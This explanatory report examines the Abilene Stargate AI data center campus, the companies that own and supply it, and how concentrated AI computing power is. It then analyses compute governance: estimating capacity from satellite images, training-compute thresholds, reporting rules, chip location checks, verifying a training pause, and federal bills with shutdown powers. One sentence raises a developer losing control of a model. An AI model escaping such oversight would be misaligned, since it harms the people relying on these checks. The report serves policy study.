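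Crusoe and Lancium plan to repeat the Abilene arrangement at Childress, in northwest Texas. Crusoe will build a campus of about 1 GW on land owned by Lancium, which will also build the electrical infrastructure. Construction was due to start in the third quarter of 2026, according to ServerNews' *Crusoe и Lancium построят в Техасе очередной гигаваттный ИИ ЦОД* (2026). Meta, which had passed over Abilene, reportedly signed for 1.6 GW from Crusoe, split between Childress and a site in Missouri (ServerNews' *Crusoe обеспечит Meta 1,6 ГВт новых мощностей ЦОД* (2026)).

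In August 2026, Lancium announced a collaboration with Nvidia, under which its campuses will serve as sites for Nvidia's chips, networking and software. Lancium said Nvidia had made a "strategic investment", and its law firm used the same description in *Kirkland Advises Lancium on Partnership with NVIDIA* (Kirkland & Ellis, 2026). *Nvidia to Invest Up to $3 Billion in Blackstone-Backed Power Firm* (Vaughan, Pau and Liu) reports, citing unnamed sources, that Nvidia agreed to invest $2 billion, plus another $1 billion as Lancium secures more power, in a deal that valued Lancium at about $10 billion. That figure is enterprise value, which counts debt as well as shares, so it doesn't imply that Nvidia will own 30% of the company. The investment firm Blackstone remains a major backer.

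Nvidia has made similar deals with companies that rent out computing. It invested $2 billion in the cloud company CoreWeave in January 2026 (Wang, 2026, *Nvidia invests $2B in CoreWeave for strategic hardware agreement*). It also has an option to invest $2.1 billion in IREN, a data center operator that plans to deploy up to 5 GW of Nvidia-based infrastructure (IEEE ComSoc, *Nvidia strategic partnership with IREN targets 5G Watts AI infrastructure buildout*). Including Lancium, the deals total up to $7.1 billion, less than a fifth of Oracle's reported chip order for Abilene alone. These fairly small investments give Nvidia influence over where its chips will have room and power.

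The supply of chips is much more concentrated than the supply of land. Epoch AI estimates that chips from Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon and Huawei provide the vast majority of the world's dedicated AI computing. Google and Amazon design theirs largely for their own data centers, which leaves a developer such as Oracle with few alternatives to Nvidia.

The five largest American hyperscalers, which Epoch AI lists as Google, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, owned 71% of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone held about 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of the total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. The other four together held about 46%.

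These shares are a year old, as is the best available world total of about 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025. Abilene had 255,000 at that time, or 1.3%. Abilene's million would be 5% of the 2025 total, but the total has grown since, so the campus's share today is below 5%. Electricity allows a more current comparison. Abilene has about 5% of the 15.7 GW of IT power at the 99 sites in Epoch AI's directory, though the directory omits many smaller sites.

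OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their computing, mainly from Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, as Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) explains. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* (2026) estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together probably used fewer than 4 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, a fifth of all the chips sold. It also estimates that Google DeepMind used slightly under half of Google's total, which would bring the four developers' share to about a third.

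### Do such sites concentrate frontier AI?

One concern is that only a few companies will be able to train the most capable models. Analysts cited in Network World's *Google owns the most AI compute, and it built it its way* (2026) warned that the concentration of computing could determine how fast AI develops. Data on the largest sites support this concern more than the world totals do. Four developers, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceXAI, are the main known or likely users of the five largest sites, which hold 28% of the IT power in Epoch AI's directory. A newcomer can rent a few thousand chips from many companies, but very few places could offer it a single cluster of 100,000, like the one OpenAI rented for GPT-6 Astra.

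Cost has the same effect, since Epoch AI estimates that the three unfinished Stargate sites in the table would cost between $37 billion and $66 billion each. Together with Abilene, they would give Oracle 12.6 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2028, all serving OpenAI. That is well over half as much AI computing as had been sold worldwide by the end of 2025. Large companies are also buying sites that smaller ones have prepared. Google acquired a site in Wyoming after Crusoe had secured the approvals and planned the power supply.

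The opposing case starts from the fact that frontier developers do not hold most AI computing. Google and Meta use much of theirs for advertising and recommendations, and cloud companies rent chips to thousands of customers. This is some protection against a monopoly on AI services. It is less reassuring about frontier training, because a hyperscaler with its own AI laboratory could move chips from other work to training. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* shows this by listing the competing uses.

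Separate ownership matters more, because no one company controls the whole of Abilene, and a landlord that loses a tenant has good reason to find another, even among the former tenant's competitors. In May 2026 SpaceX, which owns a rival AI developer, agreed to let Anthropic use all of Colossus 1, its older Memphis data center, with an estimated 276,000 H100-equivalents (Epoch AI's *Colossus 1*).

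Such deals make it harder for one developer to pull far ahead of the others, but they have done less to widen the group. Colossus 1 went from SpaceXAI to Anthropic, and the Abilene expansion went from OpenAI to Microsoft after Nvidia had offered it to Meta. Cursor, a coding-tool maker that shares Colossus 2, is the only user in the table from outside the largest AI developers and technology companies, and it gained access through a partnership with SpaceX.

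## What Abilene shows about governing AI through its hardware

Few companies can use a site like Abilene, and even fewer make the chips that fill it. Compute governance takes advantage of this concentration to oversee or control AI through the chips and data centers it needs. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024) bases the case for this approach on four properties of AI hardware. Large-scale training takes thousands of chips in buildings that draw a lot of power, so outsiders can detect it. Chips are physical objects, so a government can keep them from someone, which is much harder with data, algorithms or a trained model. Computing power is easy to measure and report. And a handful of firms dominate chip design, chip fabrication and the lithography machines that print the finest circuits. A government could use these properties to find out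 who is building advanced AI and to influence who gets to build it.

The United States had a rule of this kind when construction began at Abilene. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 told companies to report any AI computing cluster in a single data center with a peak speed above 10²⁰ operations per second, including its location. One Abilene building has about two and a half times that speed, and Oracle, which owns the chips, would have had to report it. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the day before OpenAI announced Stargate. Since then the public has learned the size of the campus from company statements and outsiders with satellite images.

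### Measuring the campus from outside

Epoch AI estimates a data center's IT power from its cooling equipment. Chips turn nearly all their electricity into heat, and the equipment that removes that heat usually stands outdoors. At Abilene, satellite images show rows of rectangular units with 24 fans each, which Epoch AI's *Methodology* identifies as air-cooled chillers. Epoch AI used the specifications of hundreds of cooling products to work out how a chiller's capacity depends on its number of fans. It multiplies that capacity by the number of chillers to get the site's cooling capacity, then divides by an overhead factor to get IT power, because power supplies and lighting also give off heat.

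The next step is to estimate the number of chips from the building's power. Nvidia rates each GPU in a GB200 system at up to 1.2 kilowatts, and Epoch AI multiplies by 1.74 to cover the rest of the server, the network and other equipment. At about 2.1 kilowatts per GPU, a building has enough power for about 49,000 GPUs, close to Epoch AI's figure of 50,000. Multiplying the number of GPUs by the peak speed of each, about 5 quadrillion 8-bit operations per second, gives the building's computing capacity.

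Permits and company statements can be used to check power estimates. For Abilene, six sources and methods put facility power at 139 to 190 MW per building, and Epoch AI settled on 147 MW. Across eight buildings, the range is 1.1 to 1.5 GW. The estimates are precise enough to show that the campus is among the largest in the world, but the 0.4 GW between the low and high ends is as much power as a big data center uses.

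Epoch AI's cooling model gave nearly exact estimates in the two cases where Epoch AI could compare them with a known capacity. The estimates ranged from 77% to 118% of less direct reference values, but Epoch AI had tuned the model on the same data, which makes it look more accurate than it is.

The 618 MW that Oracle disclosed in September 2026 is exactly six times Crusoe's figure of 103 MW per building. The match shows that two companies with inside knowledge agree, and that Epoch AI was right to rely on the figure. It is weaker evidence that anyone can work out a building's capacity from its chillers. Epoch AI's count of working buildings had also fallen behind. In late July it counted four and noted that the other four had roofs but that nobody had confirmed they were operating. Six weeks later Oracle said it had delivered two of those.

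Satellite images are less reliable for predicting when a company will switch on its buildings than for showing what it has built. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, published in November 2025, forecast that Abilene would pass 1 GW of facility power in July 2026. That takes seven buildings at 147 MW each, but only four were running in July, with a total of about 590 MW. Epoch AI now estimates that the campus passed 1 GW around the start of November 2026, three to four months late.

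The method can also fail badly at an unfamiliar site. Epoch AI mistook one kind of cooling equipment for another at Microsoft's Wisconsin data center and first put it at 1.5 GW, which is unrealistic for a building of its size. Amazon's standard buildings can hold tens of thousands of chips but have no obvious fans outside. Epoch AI estimates that its directory covers 46% of the world's working AI computing capacity, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. Much of the rest may be in smaller data centers, but a government looking for an undeclared site would still have to rule out many buildings.

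Even a perfect estimate of capacity would not show what the chips are computing. An infrared camera can show that a building is in heavy use, but it can't distinguish a training run from a busy day for ChatGPT because both give off the same heat.

### What a training threshold still separates

Most AI laws set their thresholds by the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, rather than by the buildings where the training happens. Above this training-compute threshold, legal duties apply to the model's developer. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk above 10²⁵ operations. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets its threshold at 10²⁶, as does New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus that developers of such models should adopt and publish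 safety frameworks.

Abilene shows how quickly hardware has caught up with these thresholds. The full campus has an estimated peak of 2.02 × 10²¹ 8-bit operations per second. If a training run achieves 30% of that, an assumed but plausible figure, it performs about 6.1 × 10²⁰ operations per second. At that rate, it would reach the European threshold in less than five hours and 10²⁶ operations in about 46 hours. A single building would take about 15 days to reach 10²⁶.

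The 46-hour figure applies only if all eight buildings work on one job as a single cluster, which OpenAI has not said it has done. At the same utilization, the 100,000 GPUs that trained GPT-6 Astra would pass 10²⁶ in under eight days.

A developer needs about 8,600 of the same GPUs, a sixth of one building, to reach 10²⁶ operations in 90 days. If Epoch AI's figure for capital cost is spread over five years, using that hardware for three months costs about $34 million, before electricity and the owner's profit. Reaching 10²⁵ operations in the same time requires 860 GPUs and costs $3.4 million.

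This gives some support to David Sacks, an investor who has advised Trump on AI. In October 2026 he attacked a bill drafted by Anthropic that would treat models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations as frontier models. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports his warning that the bill would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. A well-funded startup can afford $3.4 million. The higher threshold still separates companies that put tens of millions of dollars into one model from everyone else, but that group is no longer limited to the handful at the frontier.

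Lawmakers have responded by adding tests based on money. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), as introduced in July and since revised, sets the threshold for a "frontier developer" at 10²⁶ operations. A frontier developer must publish a safety framework only if it also has more than $50 million in revenue and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years. For the top tier, the thresholds are $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending.

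More efficient algorithms create the opposite problem, because a dangerous model could fall below the threshold if a new method achieved the same ability with a tenth of the computing. Under the July text, officials must consider algorithmic efficiency when they review the threshold, but they can only raise it. Raising it helps small companies as computing gets cheaper, but doesn't address capable models that need less computing.

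Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Act sets no threshold for training operations. It covers any model that performs well on tasks posing serious risks to security or public safety, according to King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026). This approach handles efficient algorithms better than a threshold does, but a developer may not know whether the law applies until it tests the model. By contrast, it can calculate how many operations it will use before training starts, based on the chips it has rented. A threshold is therefore a reasonable trigger for closer examination, even though it is a poor measure of danger.

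Inference weakens thresholds further, because a finished model can often do better if it uses more computing on each answer. The FRONTIER text counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning toward the 10²⁶ threshold, but not ordinary use. Rules that apply to a whole site don't have this gap, because they cover both training and ordinary use.

### What each company could report

In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud providers verify who their foreign customers are and report when those customers train large models. A similar rule for domestic customers would make Oracle the reporting company at Abilene. Oracle knows that its customer is OpenAI, how many chips OpenAI rents and for how long. From that it can calculate the most computation OpenAI could have done, but this maximum is too high to be useful. Six buildings running at peak speed for 30 days would perform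 3.9 × 10²⁷ operations, almost 40 times the American threshold, so Oracle could truthfully report every month that OpenAI might have crossed it.

A useful report would have to separate training from inference. Oracle might be able to distinguish them partly from network traffic and from how long the same chips work together, but only OpenAI has the full record of its jobs. Crusoe can measure each building's power and cooling. Detailed meter readings offer a weak clue, since GPUs training one model tend to raise and lower their power use together, while inference follows users' daily activity. However, operators have good electrical reasons to smooth out such swings. From the substations, Lancium could confirm little more than how much power the campus draws.

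When training is spread over several sites, each company sees less of it. Each of OpenAI's cloud providers can count only the chips it supplies. Splitting a run doesn't remove the developer's legal duty, which depends on the total, but a regulator would have to add up several companies' reports to notice a breach. Pretraining is hard to divide between distant sites because the chips must constantly exchange results. Reinforcement learning is easier to divide, since many machines can generate answers separately and send them back. As reinforcement learning takes up more of training, regulators will learn less from monitoring a single large campus.

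The effect of such reporting on privacy depends on how much detail it requires. Totals of chips and hours at Abilene would expose commercial secrets but hardly any personal data, because the campus has a single customer. Inspecting the jobs themselves would expose more personal data, since inference jobs include people's conversations with ChatGPT. A rule limited to quantities and training records would avoid most of that exposure. On a cloud with thousands of customers, though, even totals could reveal which small company is about to launch a model.

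Checking a chip's location requires less. A trusted server sends a message to the chip, the chip returns a signed reply, and the server measures the delay. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 km in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 km away. The Chip Security Act, which members of both parties introduced in May 2025, would require some form of location verification for advanced chips sold abroad.

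At Abilene, Oracle would have to keep the location-check system working and Nvidia would probably supply it, but the checks would only confirm that the chips are where everyone already knows they are. Location checks matter more for exports. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reported that Nvidia's Jensen Huang told Congress in December 2026 that he had been unaware of Nvidia chips being diverted to China through a company called Megaspeed. Senator Elizabeth Warren questioned his earlier assurance that he had counted every chip shipped to the company. Location checks would give both of them better evidence than an assurance.

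Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal want to go further. Their 2025 bill, in the text published by congress.wiki, calls for proposals for "automated and continuous monitoring" of AI hardware. If that monitoring extends to what a chip is computing, it raises the privacy problem that location checks mostly avoid.

### Checking a pause on training

*September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused training of its most capable models that month, after Anthropic's chief executive called on the industry to slow down. Satellite images of Abilene could not have confirmed the pause, because OpenAI could have moved the GPUs to inference.

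The same problem would affect an international limit. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has said he would support a pause if he knew that other countries and companies were also pausing. Anthropic's Dario Amodei has made a similar conditional statement about other countries. Both statements appear in the findings of the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). These offers have little practical value unless each side can verify that the others have paused.

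Verification at a site like Abilene would need records from several companies. Satellite images could confirm that a declared campus exists and is roughly the declared size. Oracle could supply a list of its chips for inspectors to check, and power readings from Crusoe and Lancium could show whether the declared work accounts for the electricity used. OpenAI would have to do the most. It could save copies of a model at intervals during training, along with the data used between them. Inspectors would then rerun a randomly chosen stretch of the training on their own machines and check whether the result matched the next saved copy.

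This would test whether the declared training was genuine. Proving that the remaining chips did only inference would be harder, and no inspection at Abilene would reveal chips that another country had never declared. Governments would also have to let foreign inspectors near some of their most valuable commercial secrets, which may be a bigger obstacle than the technical ones.

### Limits on construction and the federal bills

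The Moratorium Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders introduced in March 2026, would halt construction and upgrades of AI data centers until Congress passes laws on AI safety, workers and local consent. It would also ban exports of AI computing hardware to countries without comparable laws. At Abilene, Crusoe would have to stop work on Microsoft's buildings, and Lancium could not add electrical equipment. Oracle might be unable to install newer chips, because the bill's definition of a data center includes server racks. The eight Stargate buildings could keep running once finished.

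Such a halt slows the growth of computing but favors companies that have already built campuses. OpenAI would keep a million H100-equivalents, while a competitor without a campus could not start building one. The Texas halt on approvals likewise spared the Stargate buildings.

Four federal bills of 2026 deal with data centers directly:

| Bill | Sites covered | Main requirement | Who would act at Abilene |
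|---|---|---|---|
| Ratepayer Protection Act | Above 100 MW | States must consider making data centers pay for the grid upgrades they need | The company that buys the grid power |
| AI Environmental Impacts Act | Above 50 MW | Annual environmental report | Crusoe, as operator |
| Data Center Tax Accountability and Disclosure Act | 25 MW or more | Disclosure of electricity, water and backup power | Crusoe, with data from Lancium |
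| AI Data Center Moratorium Act | Used for AI at scale, or above 20 MW with high-density racks or liquid cooling | Stop building and upgrading | Crusoe, Lancium and Oracle |

None of these bills is law. The House passed the Ratepayer Protection Act by 417 to 3 in September, but Senate Democrats blocked it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026). Warner's disclosure act would impose fines of up to $100,000 a day and override confidentiality clauses, including those of landlords such as Lancium. King & Spalding thought it was unlikely to pass in its current form this session.

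Their reporting rules concern the physical effects of data centers. The Office of Sen. Mark Warner (2026) explains that communities need accurate information about electricity and water to make decisions. Even the Moratorium Act, which cites the danger of human extinction, doesn't include the number of chips or what they compute among the eleven subjects it lists for the government's quarterly reports. Those subjects range from noise to cooling chemicals.

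The size limits would suit AI oversight well. The 8,600 GPUs that can reach 10²⁶ operations in 90 days need about 18 MW of IT power, or 25 MW of facility power at Abilene's ratio. Warner's bill would cover nearly every site that could train such a model on its own in three months with this hardware. If the bill's form also required the number and type of chips, the government would already have the figure that Epoch AI has to estimate from cooling fans.

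The three main bills on frontier AI put their duties on developers, which at Abilene means OpenAI. According to Hashim and colleagues, the SAFE AI Act, the MONITOR Act and the revised FRONTIER Act would all have a new regulator in the Commerce Department set up evaluations, and would let the government block dangerous models. The SAFE AI Act comes closest to compute governance, because it would let the government limit the "inputs to the development of frontier models". Computing is an obvious input, and Oracle's records would be an obvious way to check compliance, but the limit would bind the developer. Most of the act's measures would take 18 months to start. If the largest sites kept doubling every seven months, they would be about six times as big by then.

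A government could also use each of these powers to punish a company or protect a favored one. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs promises due process alongside "targeted emergency authority" to stop dangerous models. A separate bill sponsored by Representative Ted Lieu would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026).

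The effect of such an order depends heavily on which company receives it. OpenAI can withdraw one model and leave the others running. Oracle can cut off OpenAI's access to the campus, and Crusoe or Lancium can cut the power, which would stop every job in the buildings. An order to Oracle, Crusoe or Lancium would work without OpenAI's cooperation. That could be essential if OpenAI had lost control of a model, but it would also let an administration shut down a company's computing before a court had heard its side. Some of these powers already exist in practice, which strengthens the case for putting them in a statute with limits and a right of appeal. Hashim and colleagues write that the MONITOR Act's licensing system would in effect formalize what the Trump administration is already doing.
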